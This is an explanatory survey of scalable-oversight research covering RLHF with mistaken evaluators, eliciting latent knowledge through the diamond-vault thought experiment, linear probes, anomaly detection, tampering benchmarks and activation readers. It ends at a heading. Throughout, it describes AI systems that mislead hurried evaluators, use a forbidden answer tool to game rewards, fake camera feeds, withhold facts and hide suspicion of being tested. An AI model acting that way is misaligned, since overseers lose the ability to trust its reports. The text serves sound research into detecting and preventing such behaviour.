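The CUDA example has an ambiguity of this kind. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to discard errors. Say that the user thinks there is a 10% chance that it was, and values success at 10 either way (these numbers are also invented). The feedback would be the same if success were worth 0 with errors logged and 100 with errors discarded, since

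0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.

An AI trained on those values would discard its errors every time, even though the developers modelled the user's beliefs correctly.

In other cases the ambiguity vanishes, meaning that only D = 0 meets the condition. In the paper's second example, an agent installs Python and then NumPy, which needs Python. By default the log mentions NumPy only when its installation fails, so a log that mentions only Python could mean that NumPy is installed or that the agent never tried to install it. The value of each outcome can still be worked out from the user's scores for all the logs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that doing nothing is worth 0, a failed NumPy installation without Python is worth −4, and Python followed by a failed NumPy installation is worth −3. Because rewards add up, Python alone must be worth 1. If the user scores the ambiguous log at 6 and thinks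 both explanations equally likely, Python with NumPy must be worth 11, since (1 + 11)/2 = 6.

Lang and colleagues tried both methods on these examples with a simulated user. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four settings they report, while the method that accounted for the user's beliefs found it in three. They consider one of those three successes lucky, because the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred G.

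### Beliefs about features

No real user assigns a probability to every possible course of events on a computer, so Lang and Forré's *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or contains a vulnerability. The true score is the sum of each feature's value times the degree to which it is present. The evaluator's score instead uses the degree to which the evaluator *believes* it is present. If the true features of every possible outcome are a weighted sum of the believed features in the observations, the ambiguity disappears.

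In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator reviews four pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. The evaluator believes that none of the four has a vulnerability, so the scores contain no information about how bad one would be. Training could even end up rewarding vulnerabilities. They then add a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices. If the evaluator gives it 3 points, and gives 8 to the code with the missed vulnerability, which otherwise has the same features, then a vulnerability lowers the score by 5 points. The developers can then correct the 8 to a 3, but only if they know that the evaluator missed something in that piece of code.

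The evaluator in this example can read all of the code and still misjudges it, so the method applies to missing computation as well as missing information. The method needs only an account of what the evaluator believes, whatever the reason for the mistake.

Developers are unlikely to know an evaluator's exact concepts. Lang and Forré show that a broader model of the evaluator can replace the true one if it can represent every combination of true scores and feedback that the true one can, a condition they call covering. The broader model may leave more ambiguity, but if it leaves none, it leads to the right scores. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, where researchers have found many human concepts in a simple linear form. They have not tested this proposal experimentally.

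### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

Too little time can also distort feedback, even when all the evidence is available. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with reading questions from QuALITY and with programming problems. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests.

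The researchers trained models of about 7 billion parameters and had people evaluate the models' output before and after training. For the reading questions, they used a general reward model trained on public votes between chatbots and another trained on people's judgements of answers to QuALITY questions. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed their two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written 2.4 simple tests on average.

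| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training. Evaluators tried at least as hard as before, averaging 558 seconds per program, up from 540. On the reading questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often.

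Later work has weakened the evidence from the reading questions. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never received the story. The model in training received only the story's first few hundred tokens (short pieces of text), which were not enough to answer about 86–88% of the questions. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to make its answers sound right.

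Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full story, using a newer base model and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%. When they withheld the full story again but kept the other changes, accuracy barely exceeded chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only this setting and didn't repeat the human evaluations.

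Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that they had withheld the story to simulate people who have no time to read it, and that truncated inputs are common in popular training software. But a person with three minutes can still look up the passage an argument relies on, while a reward model without the story can't check anything. The training on reading questions therefore added a shortage of information to the shortage of time that the study was meant to examine.

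The programming result is better evidence about evaluators who are short of time, because its reward used only two of an average of 34 available tests, much as a hurried evaluator would. The software also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect.

### Choosing between the remedies

Developers can find out whether evaluators lack time or information by having them re-evaluate a sample of cases. If evaluators change many verdicts after an extra hour with the same material, they lacked time. If they change them only after seeing the full record of what the AI did, they lacked information.

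More time would have helped the students who judged programs, because they could have run more tests. The user with the empty CUDA log needs the error messages, which more time wouldn't provide. Full records take a lot of work to review, so Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few evaluations based on them with many based on partial observations.

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of more observations. They trained three small models to answer questions with a search tool, and also gave them a forbidden tool that revealed the correct answers. When they rewarded only the final answer, use of the forbidden tool rose from less than 1% to more than 99% for all three models. In a role-playing task, however, the same kind of training made two of the three models less deceptive.

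Li and colleagues then added a monitor, a second model that read the full record and had to quote evidence for any accusation. A program checked that the quotations were in the record, and a third model judged whether they supported the accusation. If they did, the model being trained lost reward. After training with this monitor, none of the models used the forbidden tool, and they answered 38–47% of the questions correctly without it.

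The monitor had to keep learning during this training. With a monitor that read the same records but didn't learn, the models still used the forbidden tool 25–97% of the time, so seeing the full record was not enough if the monitor couldn't recognise a shortcut in it. The quotation check mattered too, since one model used the forbidden tool nearly every time in a test without it.

If evaluators can't get more time or more observations, developers can still model what the evaluators believe. This adds no work for evaluators, but it succeeds only if developers know those beliefs well and the ambiguity vanishes, as it did for NumPy but not for CUDA. Evaluators could also ask the AI what it did. Honest answers would give them more observations with little effort, but training on the same evaluators' approval may produce an evaluation simulator, which answers with whatever the evaluators would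 judge to be true.

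## Eliciting what a model knows about things its overseers cannot observe

When evaluators know the right answer to a question, an evaluation simulator gives that answer because they would approve it. An honest reporter, which answers with what it believes, gives the same answer if its beliefs are correct. The two give different answers only on questions that the evaluators would get wrong, which are the questions where an overseer most needs an honest answer.

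Suppose a model learns to predict the temperature that a refrigerator's logger will record at eight each morning. Its developers can check each prediction the next day. A long power failure still affects the temperature at eight, so the model predicts better if it keeps track of the power, and it may end up representing short failures too. But this training doesn't make it report them. That would take an extra part that turns the model's internal record of the power into an answer, and the developers can't use the log to check whether that part works for short failures, because those don't show in the temperature at eight.

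AI researchers call information accessible if an overseer can check it, either directly or using other accessible information. Information that can't be checked is also accessible if the simplest model that answers the checkable questions correctly would also get it right, which is called transfer. For example, a model that predicts tomorrow's temperature well might also predict next year's, which nobody can check before training ends. All other information is inaccessible. The amount of money really in a bank account may be inaccessible, for instance, even though what the bank statement will show is accessible.

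### A diamond in a vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, describe the problem with an AI that guards a diamond. The diamond sits in a vault full of sensors and machinery too complicated for people to operate well. The AI chooses its actions as follows:

1. A predictor takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that would follow.
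2. People judge predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their judgements.
3. The system searches for actions whose predicted video people would rate highly, and carries them out.

A plan gets a high rating if it stops a thief, but also if it lets the thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and leave with the real one. To predict that the video will still show a diamond, the predictor has to take the picture into account, so in some sense it knows that the diamond is gone.

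Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of "knows". They limit themselves to clear cases, in which the question is about something concrete, the model's answer is plainly wrong, and some part of the model's computation tracks the truth and improves its predictions.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes adding a reporter, a part of the model that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" If the reporter is honest, people can reject a bad plan without understanding how it would fool the camera.

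People see the same video of an intact diamond whether or not the diamond is there, so they can't check the reporter's answer. By the argument about indistinguishable worlds, questioning the reporter wouldn't help if it can perfectly imitate an honest one. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) asks for a training method that gets the honest answer despite this informational asymmetry. Unlike someone who questions a finished AI, the developers can train the reporter on other cases where they know the answer, and they have access to its internal computations.

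### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious method is to let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything it does, and to train the reporter on their answers. The developers then hope the reporter stays honest when a stronger AI takes over.

To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while people have one for whether the diamond is in the room. An honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, translates the predictor's variables into the human ones. An evaluation simulator, their "human simulator", uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person would conclude from them.

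| Case | Is the diamond in the room? | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the vault stops the thief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: the thief takes it in plain view | No | No | No |
| Later: a picture hides the theft | No | No | Yes |

Both reporters get a perfect score in training, so the score can't determine which one the developers get. Mistakes in the training answers favour the simulator. If people mislabel 5 of 10,000 training cases in a predictable way, the honest reporter loses points on all five, while the simulator copies the mistakes and loses none. Christiano and colleagues think developers could reduce such errors, for example by penalising an answer only when people are confident that it is wrong. They therefore assume perfect labels for most of their analysis and ask what else could favour honesty.

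They work through proposals as a game between a builder, who suggests a training method, and a breaker, who describes a possible world, even an unlikely one, in which it fails. They choose this strict standard because they worry that a method that relies on AI being unable to outsmart people could fail soon after AI becomes able to.

### Giving the evaluators more time and knowledge

Giving evaluators more time with each video adds computation but no information. The extra time helps if a flicker reveals that the picture is fake, but a good enough fake leaves nothing for them to notice.

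Another proposal has one person operate the vault and try to fool a second person who is watching. The operator, who knows the plan, then supplies the training answer. This answer mostly saves computation rather than adding information, because the observer sees the same video and the same actions. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. With enough time, the observer would have checked all 100, including number 9.

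That is also why it fails. An evaluation simulator can match the operator's answers by imitating a more thorough observer who does check all 100. If the vault's AI later exploits a property of transistors that no person knows about, this simulator will still report that the diamond is safe, whereas an honest reporter would not.

AI assistants could teach people more about the world, supplying computation when they work through arguments and information when they run new experiments. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that debate and similar methods make these assistants honest. Even then, gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network by many small adjustments, may acquire some knowledge with less computation than science would need. For instance, training a model to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that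 can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for new ideas, says that people could eventually understand the missing facts, but not within the available computing budget. An evaluation simulator could then imitate the best-informed people possible within that budget, and would miss whatever they miss.

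Imitative generalisation is meant to close this gap. It uses gradient descent to search for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. This gives people learned facts, which are information, in a form they can use. But the best picture for predicting videos might not include diamonds or thieves. People who adopted it could predict every pixel and still not know how to tell whether the diamond was there. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things that a model of the world is about.

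### More sensors and new experiments

Some of the proposals in the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* supply information more directly. Developers could install extra cameras or microphones that the predictor is not trained to predict, and give the recordings to the people who answer the training questions. But if the AI can work out where these sensors are, an evaluation simulator can also predict their readings and answer the way a person who had seen all the readings would.

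Developers could also train a model to predict a sensor's readings from a description of the sensor, then ask it about thousands of sensors they never built. All of the training examples would come from real sensors, so nobody knows how the model would treat an imaginary one. If the vault's AI would have found the sensor and tampered with it, the model might correctly predict the falsified reading.

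An AI could instead suggest an experiment after the event, such as building an X-ray machine to look for the diamond. This fails if the vault's AI controls the instruments that record the result. Carrying out the suggested experiment could also cause the tampering. In the most extreme case, tiny machines replace everything in the room with copies and respond convincingly to any test, for example by producing the sound and the yolk when someone cracks an egg.

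Another proposal relies on computation instead of additional observations. People compare a plan with similar plans that would visibly tamper with the camera. If two plans start with the same steps and one ends with an impossible image on the screen, the other is suspicious too. But some plans might stop working if a single step changed, so there would be no similar plans with visible tampering to compare them with.

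The Alignment Research Center says these failures are possible but doesn't estimate how likely they are. Extra sensors could be very useful against an AI that can't find them all. The counterexamples are a reason not to rely on sensors alone when the AI is far more capable than the people who installed them.

### Penalties on the reporter's inner workings

Developers can also add a penalty to the training loss to try to make training produce an honest reporter rather than an equally successful evaluation simulator. Such penalties give the evaluators no extra computation or information. They rely on differences in how the two reporters work internally.

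A penalty on complexity might favour honesty, because an evaluation simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while an honest reporter needs only a translation. This advantage disappears if the predictor is large enough. Suppose the model of human reasoning takes a million parameters and the translation takes 100,000. A bigger predictor that represents the world in terms of atoms might need a translation of ten million parameters, because the translation has to define "person" and "diamond" as arrangements of atoms. The penalty would then favour the simulator, which still needs only a million.

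Another proposal is to penalize the reporter for computation time. The simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even one question, whereas the honest reporter can often look up something the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables and a large share of them bear on the question, looking up the answer could take longer than imitating a person. Christiano and colleagues consider this proposal more promising than the earlier ones, because training questions that demand very hard reasoning might slow the simulator down. They don't know how to find enough questions that are hard for the simulator but easy for the honest reporter. An encrypted message, for example, could be too hard for both.

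*Late results.* Penalising a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late should favour honesty. An honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond, while a simulator seems to need the whole predicted video, which is computed last. But the penalty can fail if the thief first rigs the camera perfectly and then steals the diamond only if nobody will find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the predictor has not yet worked out whether the theft will happen. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it finds that *either* the diamond will be safe *or* people will think so can therefore answer earlier than the honest one.

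A reporter that translates what a predictor knows works only with that predictor, whereas one that simulates a human's judgement works with any predictor that produces videos. Developers could penalise reporters that work with many predictors, but a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers otherwise. This check adds little complexity if the predictor has a short description, such as a few physical laws that apply to a vast number of atoms.

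*Inconsistent answers.* An evaluation simulator's answers can be plausible individually but form a strange pattern together. Suppose one way of accessing the computer's memory helps the vault's AI tamper with the camera, and people don't know this. When the AI uses it, the AI tampers with the camera 49% of the time and the vault stops the thief 1% of the time, so the video shows a safe diamond in about half of these cases. People who see a safe diamond consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely, and hardly ever expect both. The simulator therefore reports each in about 25% of cases and almost never reports both, although two unrelated events of that frequency would coincide about 6% of the time. The honest reporter reports tampering in 49% of cases and a successful defence in 1%, and the two coincide about as often as chance predicts.

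A penalty on such patterns would favour honesty, unless the simulator learned which patterns people look for and avoided them. This takes extra computation, because the simulator doesn't know which other cases the evaluators will compare. Christiano and colleagues liken this to proofs with several provers who cannot communicate, where a verifier can check far more than with one prover because the provers must give consistent answers without hearing each other's questions. They suspect that, for a very large predictor, a simulator could still cheat with less computation than an honest reporter would need to translate, but they describe their argument as far from conclusive.

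In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. If developers had to act without one, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and reject a plan if *any* of them reported tampering. A reporter that raises an alarm when a person would see nothing wrong is probably not imitating a person. This reasoning fails if training rewards some reporters for raising alarms.

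### Theorems about flawed and flawless feedback

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates the problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with a node for each fact, each decision and the reward. Arrows show what influences what, and an arrow from a fact to a decision means that whoever makes the decision can see that fact. A fact is observable for a decision-maker if it has such an arrow, and latent otherwise. In the clinic, the record of the refrigerator's current is observable for the AI but latent for the pharmacist, so the reward for the AI's answer can't depend on it directly.

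An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it is the AI's best guess. For a question about a fact Y, the answer y is honest if

P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible answer ŷ,

where o is what the AI observes and P_A is the probability that the AI assigns. A football referee who follows a linesman's call is honest even if the linesman, who is right 99% of the time, has made a mistake. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for an AI that is capable enough and whose observations settle the answer. Developers who can recognise true answers can therefore encourage honesty by rewarding them.

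Their Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make mistakes in training. Let E be the answer the evaluator believes is right. A mistake is learnable if, given what the AI observes, the most probable value of E differs from the most probable value of Y. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, every AI that earns the highest possible expected reward is dishonest.

For example, the pharmacist concludes from the morning log that the power held on a night when it failed. The AI, which tracks the current, knows about the failure and can predict the pharmacist's verdict. "The power held" earns a reward of 1 and "the power failed" earns 0, so the highest-scoring AI gives the false answer. If the pharmacist instead knew what had happened but marked the wrong box at random 5% of the time, an honest answer would earn 0.95 on average and a dishonest one 0.05. In this theorem, an AI counts as dishonest if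 it gives even one dishonest answer, so a dishonest AI might still be honest about everything that the pharmacist judges correctly.

Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. The proof compares an AI that aims to give true answers with an AI that aims to agree with the evaluator:

1. In training, the evaluator's answer is always the true one, so both AIs behave in the same way and earn the full reward.
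2. In some situation outside training, the evaluator is wrong, and the AIs give different answers.
3. If the training method might produce any AI that performs perfectly in training, it might produce the one that agrees with the evaluator.

Suppose someone watches the clinic's refrigerator every night during training, so the pharmacist's verdicts are all correct. Once that person stops watching, an evaluation simulator will report whatever the log indicates.

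The third step assumes that the method is *indifferent* between AIs that perform perfectly in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. The theorem therefore covers only indifferent methods, although the paper's abstract says that no method using feedback on behaviour alone can produce an honest AI with certainty. If somebody showed that gradient descent favours honest reporters among those with perfect scores, the theorem wouldn't apply, even though the feedback still concerned only behaviour. The conclusion follows almost immediately from indifference, so the theorem is most useful as a statement of what a solution has to change.

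Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which removes the ontology mismatch that troubled Christiano and colleagues. This makes the negative results stronger, since honesty isn't guaranteed even without that mismatch. Friedl and colleagues ignore differences in computing power too, and assume that every AI makes the best possible use of its model of the world, so missing information is enough to cause the problem.

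Theorem 5.2 establishes only a risk, so training on flawless feedback may still happen to produce an honest AI. Developers could give evaluators trusted access to more facts, so that an honest reporter and an evaluation simulator would differ in fewer situations. They could also base feedback on the AI's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest for future work.

Payment schemes such as peer prediction don't solve the problem as *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines it. They can make honesty worthwhile only when someone pays, but a solution requires an AI that stays honest after training, when its answers are no longer rewarded.

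### Whether honesty is the natural way to generalise

Optimists hope that training favours honesty without special measures. The predictor has already computed what happened to the diamond, so the most natural way to answer a question may be to put that into words. An evaluation simulator is less direct because it has to predict what a person would think. Christiano and colleagues find this argument plausible at first sight.

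*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) points to some evidence for it. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, and a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers can avoid some of the weaker model's mistakes. If honesty is the simplest rule that fits the feedback well, a few errors in the feedback may not matter.

But some errors are simple too, such as the rule "agree with the user", which is easy to learn and earns a lot of approval. A preference for simple rules would also favour the evaluation simulator if the honest translation is very long. The simulator may add little to the predictor, since a predictor that has learned to anticipate what people do already contains a model of how they think. Which reporter is simpler will depend on the model, and neither the vault examples nor the theorems establish the answer for real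 systems.

Harris and colleagues try to influence how a model generalises by describing its evaluator to it. In training, each task comes with a statement of how reliable its feedback is. After training, the model is told that its evaluator is ideal. They tested this on one-digit additions. The model had to say whether a user's answer was right, and a simulated evaluator rewarded it for agreeing even when the answer was wrong. The rate of wrongful agreement was 47.9% after ordinary training, 47.6% after training with random descriptions of the evaluator, and 21.6% after training with accurate ones, so the content of the descriptions mattered. The method worked in six of nine training runs.

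This small result is encouraging, but the researchers knew exactly how much their simulated evaluator favoured agreement. Developers whose evaluators can't see a power failure may not know when the feedback is unreliable, and might then be unable to describe the feedback accurately.

Another approach builds the distinction between facts and opinions into the model's language. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a predictor that treats "the diamond is in the room" and "a person says that the diamond is in the room" as different kinds of statement. Users could then ask whether the diamond is in the room, rather than what a person would say about it. The paper notes that beliefs the model can't express as statements might remain hidden.

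Experiments on elicitation need a model that demonstrably knows something and withholds it. Finke (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, trained such models on the task of finding security flaws in code. The models withhold a flaw when they think the overseer doesn't know about it, and otherwise report it. They keep their ability to find flaws and resist attempts to extract the answers they withhold. Researchers can use these models to compare elicitation methods, but not to estimate how often ordinary training would produce an evaluation simulator, because Finke trained them to withhold answers.

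## Reading a model's knowledge from its internals

When an AI tracks a refrigerator's electric current, a power failure changes the numbers inside the model even if the AI then reports that nothing happened. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes new lists from them layer by layer until it produces its next word. Its weights, set during training, determine each step. Developers have the weights and can save every activation.

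The argument about indistinguishable worlds assumed that nobody reads the prover's inner workings. Developers who save the activations have more evidence than the morning log. If the activations differ between a night when the power failed and a night when it held, those two worlds are no longer indistinguishable for them, although the log reads 4°C in both. They still can't tell which lists of numbers mean "the power failed", so part of their shortage of information has become a problem of decoding. (Whether they already count as having information that they can't decode is a separate question.)

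Decoding a model's activations can recover only what they represent when they are recorded. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) notes that a model trained to keep a secret can refuse a direct question without representing the secret in its activations at all, so decoding them would not reveal it.

A pharmacist who uses the AI as an online service receives only its answers, so she is no better off than before. Anyone can download open-weight models such as Qwen or Gemma and inspect them, and most of the experiments described here used such models. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) also includes tests of a closed model, Claude Haiku 3.5, but the co-authors who worked at Anthropic ran them. If a company tells an outside overseer that it looked inside its model and found nothing wrong, the overseer cannot check this independently.

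### Linear probes

A linear probe is the simplest kind of decoder. Researchers train one to recognise true statements as follows:

1. They collect statements that they know to be true or false.
2. They run each statement through the model and save the activation h from one layer.
3. They choose a list of weights θ and a number b so that p = σ(θ·h + b) is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
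4. They apply the same θ and b to new activations.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether probes work on a model that gives wrong answers, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained 96 models, one for each combination of eight base models and twelve sets of questions. Each model answered correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and made a systematic mistake if it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, when the prompt contained Bob, the model accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

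The researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best type of probe reached 0.79 on average. Probes trained to reproduce Bob's answers reached 0.53, and probes given the right answers and Alice's prompts reached 0.87. The best type therefore recovered about 75% of the difference between those two scores. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

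These results are better than the theory guaranteed, because the right answer and the model's output are the same in Alice's prompts, so a probe could have learned to predict either. When Bob's name appeared, probes on the middle layers mostly kept tracking the right answer, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to tracking the model's output. Success also varied by subject, with the best type of probe recovering 92% of the difference on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40% on science questions.

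### Searching for consistency

Training a probe requires statements with known answers, which are missing where an overseer most wants help. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find what a model knows without using such answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

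They write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and save both activations. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, because otherwise the most obvious difference between the two would be the last word. They then look for a probe that gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ with a low average value of

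[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 score 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 score 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Across ten datasets and five models, this method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% when the researchers asked the models directly and 83.7% for probes trained on the right answers. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but didn't lower the method's accuracy on that model.

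The trouble is that many things besides truth are consistent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of a question can achieve a perfect score. Let h be 1 for questions that have the feature and 0 for the rest, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0.

"The log will read 4°C" therefore satisfies the formula just as well as "the power held all night".

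Farquhar and colleagues also showed this in practice. They took film reviews that the method could sort into positive and negative, and added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes instead sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. In another test, each review came with the opinion of a character called Alice, and the method found Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. This result is more worrying for oversight, because a capable model may also represent what its evaluator thinks. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods that don't use labels to have the same difficulty telling a model's own knowledge from that of someone it is simulating. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) is one attempt to deal with such distracting features.

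Being able to use unlabelled questions didn't help the search much either. Mallen and colleagues found that it recovered 54% of the difference when they ran it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they ran it on all the questions, including Bob's.

### Checking for an unusual mechanism

Developers might be able to tell that something is wrong without decoding what the model believes. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts with cases in which the vault's cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. Developers look for an explanation of how the model's computation predicts that picture, for example that light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. In a new case, they check whether the same explanation still accounts for the prediction. If a robber swaps the diamond for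 a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same but the explanation no longer holds.

ARC didn't have an adequate definition of "explanation" when it proposed this, and thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible. Experiments have used statistics instead. Mallen and colleagues recorded their probes' outputs at every layer for Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs for each new question fell outside the usual range. Their best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95, without having seen any of Bob's questions.

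Some of that success may have come from the names. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that the detectors were responding to the absence of "Alice" from the prompt. They repeated the experiment with 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like ones, and tested the detectors on held-out names. Detection became harder on most tasks. The best detector averaged 0.94 for one model and 0.79 for the other, even though it could use the unlabelled test questions. For the second model, many scores on subjects other than arithmetic were close to chance. No detector worked for every model and task.

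An alarm also doesn't show which answer is right. A harmless new situation can set it off, and someone then has to investigate.

### Benchmarks for tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four sets of problems that resemble the vault more closely. In one, the vault is a list in a computer program and the diamond is an item on the list. A protector and a robber each run some code. Three checks then measure the greatest hardness of any item in the vault, the greatest shine of any item, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". If the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and other code makes the remaining two checks return the expected results, all three checks pass even though the diamond is gone.

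A model learns to predict the checks, and the researchers try to turn it into a detector for whether the diamond is still there. They have 5,000 trusted examples, in which the checks are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 40% of the untrusted examples, all three checks pass and the diamond is safe. In another 10%, all three pass but the diamond is gone. The researchers use the right answers for the untrusted set only to score the detector at the end.

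The technique that did best on most of the four problem sets used examples of failed tampering. If one check passes and another doesn't, somebody has probably tampered with them. The technique trains a probe to distinguish such examples from trusted ones, then applies it to examples where all the checks passed. It often beat simpler methods, but on most of the sets it did much worse than a probe trained on the right answers. It also needs tampering that sometimes fails visibly, so an AI that never made a mistake would provide few examples for training the probe.

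### Models that describe activations

Each probe is trained for one fixed question. Karvonen and colleagues instead trained models to answer any question about another model's activations. They call such a model an activation oracle. Unlike an oracle in complexity theory, it is often wrong. The activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. The researchers save activations from the original model, insert them into the copy's computation at marked places in a question, and have the copy answer in words. They trained it on about a million examples with known answers, such as questions about the instructions a model had received or the text just before or after an activation.

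Researchers test methods like this on models in which they have deliberately planted a secret. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) introduced models that play a version of the game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. When the researchers applied one model's final decoding step to its earlier layers, the secret word "smile" stood out in about layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote it.

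Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the secret word 21% of the time across 20 Taboo models, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. With models that followed hidden, encoded instructions, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on facts about 100 invented people and gave the oracle activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. It recovered about 14% of the facts from open models and 35% from Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracle usually gives an answer even when it has little evidence, and doesn't indicate how reliable the answer is.

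In 2026 a second kind of reader appeared that needs no questions or answers for its main training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The first turns an activation h into a description in words, and the second tries to reconstruct h from the description alone. Training reduces the average of

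‖h − ĥ‖²,

where ĥ is the reconstruction. The descriptions eventually preserve 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

In one example of an omission that would trouble overseers, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculating tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had disagreed. According to the descriptions of its internals, it had worked out 491 before using the tool and registered the discrepancy as it gave its answer. A separate method of tracing the computation also found that the model had reached 491 early.

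The same tool suggested that Claude often suspected it was being tested without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and less than 1% in ordinary conversations. In another test, an AI auditor had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Even with the descriptions, it succeeded only 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without them.

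### Validating the decoder

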